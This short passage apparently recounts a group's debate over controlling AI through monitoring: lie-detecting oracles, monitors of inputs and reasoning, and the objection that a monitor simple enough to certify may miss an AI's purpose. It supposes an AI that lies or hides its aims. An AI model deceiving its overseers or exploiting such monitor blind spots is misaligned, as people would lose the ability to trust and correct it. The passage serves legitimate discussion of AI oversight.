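Others in the group hoped that monitoring would solve the problem. One proposed surrounding an AI with specialised oracles. One oracle would always report whether the AI was lying, and others would watch its inputs and its thinking. Each would follow simple fixed rules so that people could certify it. Someone else expected that an AI's owner could account for everything it computed, because checking is usually easier than inventing. A programmer replied that he could not even find out why his e-book reader froze. People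 can check that a machine followed its code at every step without knowing the purpose of those steps, and a monitor simple enough to certify may not be able to identify that purpose.
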